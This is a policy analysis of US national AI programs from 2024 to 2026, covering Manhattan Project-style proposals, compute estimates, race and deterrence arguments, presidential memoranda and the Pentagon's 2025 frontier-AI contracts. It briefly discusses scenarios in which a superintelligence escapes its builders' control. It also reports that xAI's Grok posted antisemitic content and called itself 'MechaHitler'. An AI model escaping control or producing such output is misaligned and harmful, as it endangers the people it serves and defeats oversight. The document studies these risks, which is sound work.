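The order also provided no new money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, and that most of the order's tasks are coordination and planning. They point to a separate $150 million that Congress had given the department for related AI work through September 2026. That is about one eight-hundredth of the $122 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project at its peak. The comparison is a little unfair, because the department already owned laboratories and supercomputers worth far more than $150 million. Even so, the order was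 much closer to a research infrastructure program than to a wartime weapons project.

The table compares the original with the three plans.

| | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's "Project" | USCC's program | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | US Army, with contractors | Merged companies in a joint venture with the government | Separate companies under federal contracts | Department of Energy, with outside partners |
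| **Secrecy** | Hidden even from the vice president | Secure site and vetted staff, but Congress informed | No specific proposal | Security rules for data and users |
| **Money** | 0.4% of GDP at its peak | Trillions of dollars | Multiyear funding, with no amount given | No new funds in the order |
| **Goal** | Atomic bomb | Superintelligence | AGI | AI for scientific research |
| **Rival** | Nazi Germany | China and other authoritarian states | China | None named, but "a race for global technology dominance" |

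The Genesis Mission had little direct effect on the ability to pause. Every developer could still halt its own training, and the government gained no new power to order a halt. The mission matters more as an example of how readily officials described even a program to speed up materials science in the language of a wartime race.

### How large a national project could be

In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published Berg and Ho's estimate of how much computation a Manhattan Project for AI could put into training one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine the private sector's computing resources and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo programs had at their peaks. They also assumed ample political support.

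Their answer was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and 500 times that used to train xAI's Grok 3, which they took to be the largest model to date.

One of their calculations starts from Apollo's peak of 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year in 2025 terms, spent for three years. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware. One dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they expected that figure to improve by 30% a year. Training would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Less precise arithmetic would double the output:

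0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to US companies and doesn't take government budgets into account. It yields the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the two results.

Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. Plants above 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho thought the project could avoid this delay, because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They were less sure about other obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, heavy demand could raise prices, and the preliminary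 experiments for such a large model take time and cannot easily be sped up with more money.

The two calculations give similar results because private buyers were already on course to spend about as much as an Apollo-sized program. The government would therefore contribute mainly by putting the chips under one management. Berg and Ho estimated that this step alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. A single site drawing 7.4 gigawatts would be easy to find and physically easy to switch off, but officials would have about a year less to decide whether to do so.

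### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also make it dangerous. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, through a leap sudden enough to defeat even an opponent's nuclear deterrent. They also suppose that states understand this and put their own survival first.

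If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own existence and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid that danger in three ways, none of them promising. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing either. It might hide the project, but construction on this scale is hard to hide. Or a rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no lead to give up for safety work. Good security would not remove the problem, since a rival that cannot steal the results has more reason to attack.

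A project that escaped attack might still lose control of the system it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a system able to overpower any military would also threaten its makers, and that a sudden leap in ability leaves the least time to develop ways to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge enough power to overthrow American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

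They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the others to keep to it. They do not say that one state should stop alone. In their example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build superintelligence. The argument therefore supports an agreed pause but gives little support to a halt ordered in one country.

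The pause that Katzke and Futerman propose is also narrow. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread. They see a superintelligence project as different because it needs enormous data centers that other states can observe, and because nobody depends on the system before it exists. They suggest keeping its training separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can check one without learning secrets about the other.

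Defense contracts could weaken Katzke and Futerman's case, which relies on a separation between military computing and the training of new models. If companies use the same data centers for both, inspections become more intrusive and governments have more reason to refuse them. Governments could still preserve the separation by placing the computers carefully.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker against someone who does not share its assumptions. The USCC recommended a race to AGI, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by building it first. Someone who wants American leadership for economic reasons could agree with them about superintelligence and still oppose a pause in ordinary AI development. However, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) later supported the case for restraint in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using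 a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Sabotage as a brake

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect a national project to provoke China, but they place their hopes in deterrence rather than a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt once led Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI. They picture a Manhattan Project for AI as a desert compound that satellites could easily see and rivals could attack. They argue that China would not wait quietly for the United States to gain a permanent advantage or lose control of the AI it built.

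They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as having insiders tamper with training data, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles or threats against other targets. Burying the data centers would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and give rivals years to interfere.

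They hope for a stalemate that delays superintelligence. Each government would hold back because it feared attack, so the stalemate would not require an agreement. It would also differ from a pause by developers or an ordered halt. It would cover only bids for dominance, so ordinary AI development, including military work, could continue.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because there is no reliable way to verify compliance. The second reason fits poorly with the rest of their plan. If spies can learn enough about a rival's project to know when to sabotage it, they can probably also check whether the rival is keeping a promise not to build one. Their argument about enforcement is better. They think states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force, whereas Katzke and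 Futerman believe fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to make states comply. That would require leaders on both sides to see the danger in much the same way, and Kuiken's answer to Axios suggests some influential Americans did not.

Deterrence also has critics. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that it could become dangerously unstable. If developers learned to protect their projects from spies and hackers, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on changes the scheme would need to work as a deterrent.

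There is also a tension within *Superintelligence Strategy*. It urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, but it also warns that removing AI from the military would come to endanger a nation's security, and that switching AI off will become more disruptive as people lose the skills to manage without it. This dependence argument is more telling because the paper favors military AI. But the argument is a forecast based on an analogy with the power grid, and the paper gives no evidence that armed forces had already become that dependent.

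### Whether one project would be easier to stop

The safety argument for a single project is that fewer people would have to agree to stop. When several companies compete, one that pauses alone may fall behind, and a government that wants to halt them all needs legal power over each. If the government runs a single project, it can tell its own managers to stop. A foreign government would also have one counterpart to negotiate with and fewer sites to inspect.

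In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a case where safety tests on a new system are ambiguous and its builders wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. He doubts that competing companies could coordinate to give up part of their lead for safety, and argues that a serious chain of command would be better placed to weigh the choice. Still, he is not confident that a government project would handle it competently.

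His example also shows what could go wrong. While the leaders are considering the delay, they learn that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. The people with the power to stop would also be responsible for winning the race. Governments do cancel expensive weapons programs, but seldom when they believe an enemy is close to completing the same weapon.

Secrecy would remove other checks on the project. Google's employees could campaign against Project Maven in 2018 because they knew about it and were free to resign. Researchers in the project Aschenbrenner proposes would work under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would force the project to proceed quickly and without public input, which would also give legislators and courts less opportunity to intervene.

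Centralization would therefore make an ordered halt easier to carry out, but it would probably make officials less willing to order one. It could help with an agreed pause if the government opened its sites to inspection, but would hinder one if the government hid them. Individual developers could no longer pause on their own, though their staff might still refuse to continue the work.

The USCC's program would lack the main advantage of a single project, because the companies would remain separate and could keep competing. It would also give them a government customer committed to speed and, through the DX rating, priority access to scarce chips. Each company could still pause on its own, but it would know that its rivals could use federal money and priority supplies to overtake it.

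## October 2024 to December 2025: AI leadership becomes a national security objective

Between October 2024 and December 2025, the Biden and Trump administrations both made American leadership in AI part of security policy, though neither set up a single national project to build AGI. Some of the policy documents gave agencies tasks and deadlines, while others imposed no obligations. Officials would need longer to undo a procurement system built for speed than to drop a slogan.

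### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which his 2023 executive order on AI had called for. The memorandum set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build an international framework for governing AI (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

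For the second objective, Biden gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. The group had until day 210 to recommend changes to federal procurement rules that would speed up purchases, keep safety checks and help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies also had to approve AI faster for national security systems, the computer systems that serve intelligence and military work. They had to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing centers and, where appropriate, build facilities that could run frontier models.

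Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) summarized the guidance as an instruction to buy the most powerful AI systems. But Biden set no number of models to buy and no date for buying them, and mostly told agencies to remove the causes of delay.

Biden already framed AI development as a race. He warned that without "responsible speed" the government risked losing ground to "strategic competitors", though he did not name China. He made admitting foreign AI specialists a national security priority and told the intelligence agencies to find where a foreign power could disrupt the AI supply chain.

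Biden also ordered tests of the companies' models, though the companies could decline to take part. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. These tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy had 120 days to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

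Biden left office 88 days after he signed the memorandum. Any task with a deadline of 90 days or more therefore fell to Trump's officials, including the model tests and the advice on procurement.

### Uses that the White House ruled out

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), told agencies what they could not do with AI in national security systems. Its prohibitions included:

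- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- inferring someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people overseeing the estimate;
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
- removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

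Some of the other prohibitions added little to existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech. The rules on casualty estimates and nuclear weapons went further, because they restricted how the military could automate even lawful work. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

A second category, "high-impact" uses, was lawful but needed safeguards. It included using AI to label someone a suspected terrorist or as the only means of producing a finished intelligence report. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

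An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish the number of waivers annually, which would have given outsiders at least a rough measure of how often agencies put urgent operations ahead of the safeguards.

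The safeguards for high-impact uses were due to take effect within 180 days, by late April 2025. By then, the officials responsible for them worked for President Trump, who had promised to remove barriers to AI.

### Trump's first order and Vance's speech

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack, a legal database, traces the revocation to an order that cancelled a long list of Biden's actions, though many accounts credit it to Trump's AI order of 23 January.

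The revocation of the 2023 order ended a reporting requirement that the October memorandum had not contained. Under that order, the government had used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The requirement gave the government no power to stop a training run, but it meant officials could learn of the largest ones, which they would need to know about before ordering a halt.

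Trump's order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), made it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and 60 days to revise two memoranda on how civilian agencies use and buy AI. It also required them to review everything done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy.

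Biden had issued the October memorandum to fulfil his 2023 order, so it fell within the review, but Trump did not formally rescind it until June 2026. The list of prohibited uses therefore remained officially in force for more than 16 months of his second term, though it is unclear how far agencies followed it.

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance opened his speech to an international AI summit in Paris by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a highly promising technology. He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech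 on AI and the EU* highlights his line that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance did acknowledge that safety concerns would not disappear, and he supported international rules as long as they fostered AI rather than strangled it. The speech bound no agency, but the United States acted in line with it that day by not signing a joint statement that more than 60 countries endorsed (Associated Press, 2025). Although the statement would not have slowed anyone down, a government that would not sign a general declaration on AI was unlikely to propose an agreed pause.

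### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The White House invited public comments on the action plan and received more than 10,000. The March 2025 submissions from OpenAI and Anthropic show how far developers had adopted the framing of AI as a race, and where they wanted limits.

OpenAI presented the AI race as a contest between democratic AI and authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. It cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had startled investors in January, as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. In response, it asked for relief from state AI laws, legal protection for training on copyrighted material, support for data centers and energy, and faster government adoption of AI, including custom models for national security. OpenAI warned that the race would effectively be over if American companies lost access to copyrighted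 data while Chinese companies kept it.

OpenAI asked for voluntary oversight. Companies that chose to work with the federal government, through a remade AI Safety Institute, would gain protection from state rules.

Anthropic's submission proposed more safeguards. The company expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, strengthen its capacity to test American and foreign models for security risks, and help developers protect their weights from theft. But it also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and faster adoption across government. Anthropic treated safety and speed as compatible. In its argument, testing would show which models were dangerous, and export controls would preserve the lead that gave American developers time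 to deal with them.

Neither company asked for a way to stop a model that failed its tests. This omission is more striking for Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy at the time committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic did not ask the government to hold its competitors to the same commitment. It may have judged that the White House would reject such a request a month after Vance's speech.

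These submissions are better evidence that the companies reinforced the framing than that they created it. Trump had declared dominance the goal before the companies wrote them, and Biden had warned of losing ground before that. The developers added a list of practical policies for pursuing the goal and the authority of the people building the technology.

### The renamed institute and the Action Plan

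In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for regulation and censorship. The center remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess rival countries' AI and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies, tasks that had more to do with competition. The center thus kept the tests that mattered most to the military but dropped the wider concern with rights and discrimination.

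The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 and described it as a "roadmap to victory". Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) points out that the plan consists mostly of high-level recommendations. An agency's duty to act therefore often depended on later orders, contracts or funding.

The section on defense is more specific. MeriTalk quotes its call for the United States to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" while keeping that use secure and reliable. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) focused on a virtual site where the Pentagon would test AI and autonomous systems. Two other recommendations would do more to make the military dependent on AI:

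- **Permanent automation.** The Pentagon would list the tasks it most wanted to automate. Once AI could do one of them successfully, the department would try to move it to AI permanently, as quickly as was practical.
- **Priority computing.** The Pentagon would sign agreements with cloud companies and other computing providers to guarantee it priority access in a national emergency.

The first recommendation would gradually make it impossible to return to the old way of working. If a developer then withdrew the model behind an automated task, the Pentagon would have no staff or procedure to fall back on unless it had deliberately kept them. The second would put the military ahead of commercial customers for the same chips. Neither recommendation, both made in July 2025, proves that the Pentagon had become dependent by then. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 continued the push for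 speed.

The plan was permissive in some areas, but in others it accepted standards, security measures and restrictions, including stricter enforcement of chip export controls (Crossan, Franco and colleagues, 2025, *America's AI Action Plan*). *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation*, a law firm's summary, lists an objective to invest in interpretability, control and robustness, which means research into why models behave as they do and how to keep them reliable and under control. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research program led by DARPA and evaluations of frontier models by CAISI, but did not suggest that adoption should wait for the results.

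Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure, federal adoption and safety research, but said it wanted stronger export controls and a national requirement for developers to disclose their safety practices.

### Congress orders a study of AGI

Congress passed the last of these documents, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. The act is the annual law that sets defense policy. Unlike the Action Plan, it binds the Pentagon by statute.

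The act told the defense secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or reach AGI. Its work includes forecasting the technology, assessing rivals' progress toward AGI, and proposing how the department should adopt and govern such systems and manage their risks. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

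Congress asked for a study and did not order the Pentagon to build AGI or race toward it. This was much more cautious than the Manhattan Project-style program that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a year earlier. But the committee was asked only how the Pentagon should prepare for and use such systems, not whether American companies should build them.

Other provisions dealt with the AI the Pentagon already buys. Congress ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products from the department's systems, security standards for AI that would extend to contractors, and a team to develop a common way of assessing models. The committee and the assessment team could eventually give officials a better basis for refusing a dangerous model, but they could equally help the Pentagon adopt new models faster by giving it more confidence in them.

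Congress left out one provision the White House wanted, which would have overridden state AI laws. A week before he signed the act, Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that American leadership in AI would promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. State legislatures are among the few bodies outside Washington that could limit frontier developers by law, including by requiring a halt, and the order treated them as a barrier to national security.

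### What continued and what Trump dropped

The main continuity between Biden and Trump was in adoption, as both wanted agencies to get the best commercial models faster and to have a competitive market of suppliers. Both also saw China as a rival. The Action Plan names it openly, but neither Biden's October memorandum nor Trump's January order mentions it, and Vance did not name it in Paris.

The table compares the two administrations, including Trump's replacement for the Biden memorandum, the national security memorandum of June 2026.

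| | Biden, 2024 | Trump, 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Military adoption** | Faster purchasing and approval, with safeguards | Faster still, with permanent automation as a goal |
| **Tests of frontier models** | Voluntary, covering security, safety and rights | Voluntary, concentrating on security |
| **Reports on the largest training runs** | Required by the 2023 order | Requirement revoked |
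| **Prohibited military and intelligence uses** | A specific list | List withdrawn in June 2026; general bars on censorship and unlawful surveillance |
| **Checks before a risky use** | Risk assessment, realistic tests, human oversight | General duty to test; a new policy to follow |
| **International rules** | Shared norms and institutions | Light regulation; American technology as the standard |

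The White House explained the withdrawal in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which called the Biden memorandum outdated and blamed it for burdening adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement promises to respect constitutional rights but tells agencies little about how to do so. That criticism is fair, because what counts as "unlawful" surveillance depends on the government's reading of the law, whereas the 2024 list at least named particular practices.

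Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes almost the opposite view of the memorandum and an order on AI security issued the same week. He sees a more cautious, custodial approach after a period in which companies were relatively unrestricted. Parts of the memorandum support this view too. It required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and ordered common testing methods within 120 days and a new governance policy within 90. It also offered willing developers help with vetting staff, sharing threat intelligence and securing data centers, with technical support like that given to established defense contractors.

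The two readings are compatible because Trump dropped specific limits on what agencies may do with AI but kept or strengthened measures to make the systems dependable and hard to steal. A military that wants to rely on AI needs dependable, secure systems in any case, but it has less reason of its own to want limits on how it uses them.

### Whether any document provides for slowing or stopping

None of the published texts from October 2024 to December 2025 sets out a way to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. None gives an official the power to order a halt, defines a level of danger that should trigger one, or directs diplomats to explore an international agreement to pause. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex, so secret instructions could exist.

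The provisions closest to a pause are all in the Biden documents. If the AI Safety Institute or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to pass the finding to the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, which the developer could ignore. The framework's rules for the government's own use were stricter. Agencies were not to use a system that failed its tests, but the company could still sell that system elsewhere and train a larger one.

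Biden also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on engaging with competitors. Diplomats could have used such a strategy to open talks on limits. The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's speech in Paris.

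## July 2025: what the four Pentagon contracts bought

On 14 July 2025, nine days before the White House published its AI Action Plan, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts gave Anthropic and OpenAI direct agreements with the Pentagon. Until then, both had reached military users mostly through partners such as Palantir, Microsoft and Anduril. The sums on record are about 1% of the advertised figure, but contract papers the Pentagon released in 2026 describe a close relationship in which the developers advise the military on AI and can receive briefings on its plans.

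### How an other transaction agreement works

The Pentagon buys most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on how agencies run competitions, set prices and audit suppliers. Other transaction agreements fall outside it. Congress allowed them partly to attract companies that would not put up with ordinary procurement. An agreement for a prototype usually goes through these steps:

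1. An authorized office starts a project. Congress lets the heads of the military departments, the director of DARPA and other officials chosen by the defense secretary make such agreements. The four AI contracts came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022. In its announcement, the CDAO (2025) said it had used its own acquisition authority, and offered this as proof that the department could buy as fast as technology changes.
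2. The office invites proposals and picks one or more companies. As a rule, a "nontraditional" contractor must play a significant part, or the companies must pay a share of the cost.
3. The office and the company negotiate terms. Many standard clauses do not apply, so the two sides can bargain over data, intellectual property, audits and limits on use, and the results may differ from one company to the next.
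4. The company builds and demonstrates a prototype. This need not be a new machine. A pilot project that applies a commercial product to a military task also counts, so an existing language model connected to military data can qualify.
5. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded, it may give the same company a production contract without holding another competition.

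A company counts as "nontraditional", roughly, if it has not recently done Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting rules, even if it has done other defense work. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, records nontraditional participation in Google's agreement, although Google had held a place on the Pentagon's large cloud contract since 2022.

The money is usually in the last step, follow-on production. On the day the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, the Navy awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners, without competition, under the exception for production that follows a prototype. OpenAI's project was also "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", an OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier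 AI’ projects*). A company that wins a prototype agreement therefore gains a head start over developers without one.

Outsiders learn little about these deals. The Pentagon's daily list of contracts gives the company, the value and a sentence or two about the work. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that USAspending.gov, the government's public website for tracking its spending, omits other transaction agreements. An older procurement database included them, but in late February 2026 its main website began redirecting visitors to another government site, where they need an account to see the records.

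### Four agreements, not five

OpenAI almost certainly won only one $200 million contract in the summer of 2025, though press reports from that summer can give the impression that it won one in June and another in July. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) records OpenAI's agreement. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three more on nearly identical terms but none for OpenAI, and the four agreement numbers run in sequence. A CDAO official had also told DefenseScoop in June that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks. The July announcement therefore appears to have presented OpenAI's existing agreement alongside the new ones.

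The July list does not name xAI either, but its third entry is for AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. xAI very probably holds its contract through AIQ Phase, since the CDAO named four winners and the notices identify the other three.

xAI was the least expected of the four. AI Now Institute's *Musk’s xAI was a late addition* carries a former defense employee's account that the Pentagon added the company late. Its chatbot, Grok, had recently produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. President Trump had also fallen out with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, recalled. None of this kept the company out. xAI used the occasion to launch a line of products for government, which Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million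 contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported any federal agency could buy.

### What the Pentagon committed to pay

A contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend. An obligation is a sum it has legally committed, which it pays later. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company when it awarded the contracts. This table gives the latest entries in HigherGov's records.

| Company | Announced | Ceiling | Obligated | End date | Date of record |
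|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 | 15 June 2027 | 31 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |
| AIQ Phase (probably xAI) | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |

The recorded commitments total about $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million. Neither the official notices nor the database entries show how much of that $8 million the Pentagon has paid. The records for Anthropic, Google and xAI date from a month after the awards, so later commitments to those companies may be missing.

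OpenAI's record on HigherGov is more recent. It shows that the Pentagon moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the amount by one dollar. The record dates from a month after the February 2026 amendment that extended the agreement to classified networks, but it does not show any of the rest of the $200 million. The Pentagon may have paid for the classified work under another contract, or the record may be out of date.

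The Pentagon estimated in its notices that the companies would finish by July 2026, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, which matches the end dates in the table. OpenAI's agreement seems to have begun as a one-year agreement and become a two-year one.

Accounts also differed on the type of contract. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* described deals under which the Pentagon would order services as needs arose, and Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* said the companies would compete for those orders. The official notices instead describe fixed-amount prototype agreements. When DefenseScoop asked whether the Pentagon had placed any orders, a defense official declined to answer directly.

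In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov puts its value at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. Measured by money obligated, this little-noticed agreement was OpenAI's largest recorded military award at the time. Poulson pointed out that it was about 75% more than the sum committed under the $200 million contract.

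These amounts are small compared with the companies' revenue, so the 2025 contracts probably didn't leave any developer financially dependent on the Pentagon. The prospect of production contracts was a stronger incentive, and so was reputation, at least for OpenAI. Its head of national security policy, Katrina Mulligan, told DefenseScoop that the ceiling reflected the department's trust in the company.

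### What the companies were to build

The CDAO said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows". In an agentic workflow, a user gives the model a goal and it carries out a series of steps, rather than answering one question at a time as a chatbot does. The steps can include searching a database, comparing the results, drafting an order and passing it to another program. The model may do much of this without a person approving each step.

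The Pentagon did not specify the missions. Its notices refer to "warfighting and enterprise domains", where enterprise means running the organization. DefenseScoop noted that in 2024 the CDAO had listed command and control, operational planning, weapons development, autonomous systems and cyber operations under warfighting. The CDAO's list for enterprise management included finance, health records and legal analysis.

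The two sides chose different examples from this range, and OpenAI's made the work sound like a back-office project. OpenAI (2025) wrote of transforming "administrative operations", and mentioned health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing programs, and cyber defense. It added that every use must comply with its usage policy. The CDAO official who spoke to DefenseScoop the day after OpenAI's announcement said the workflows would increase "Joint Force lethality" as well as efficiency.

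Anthropic was somewhat more explicit, saying it would identify where frontier AI could help the department most and then build working prototypes, adapting its models with the department's own data. In the spring of 2026, it became public that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the pilot program to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, separately from the company's work with Palantir (*A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to the guide, the other three companies' models were not yet in use on classified systems.

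The new contracts were for adapting models to particular military problems, which takes more of a developer's time than selling subscriptions. Most military staff who used a language model in 2025 did not depend on these prototypes. The CDAO was already offering general-purpose models through an Army system run by the contractor Ask Sage, and through data platforms such as Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven's early software.

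### What the released papers describe

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept sued with the help of a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their later amendments. It described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published after the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Intercept is openly critical of military AI and, as it discloses in the article, has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so its quotations from the contracts are more useful than its characterizations of them.

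All four agreements contain a provision on sharing information, which works in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies:

- datasets for measuring how well a model performs on military tasks;
- briefings on military operations and threats;
- its plans and strategies for adopting AI.

The companies agreed to provide access to their best language models and to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies. They also promised briefings on how their models perform, on current and likely uses, and on where the technology is heading. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly. Some of the briefings would be classified.

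Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies were also to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to each stage of an imagined crisis. The Pentagon hoped all this would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, meaning that military users would find weaknesses, the developers would adjust the models, and the users would try them again.

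Finally, the companies were to forecast risks. According to the contracts, frontier developers have a clear view of the next wave of technology and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the dangers of coming models. A developer might warn, for example, that its next model will be much better at finding software flaws, so that the Pentagon can secure its networks first.

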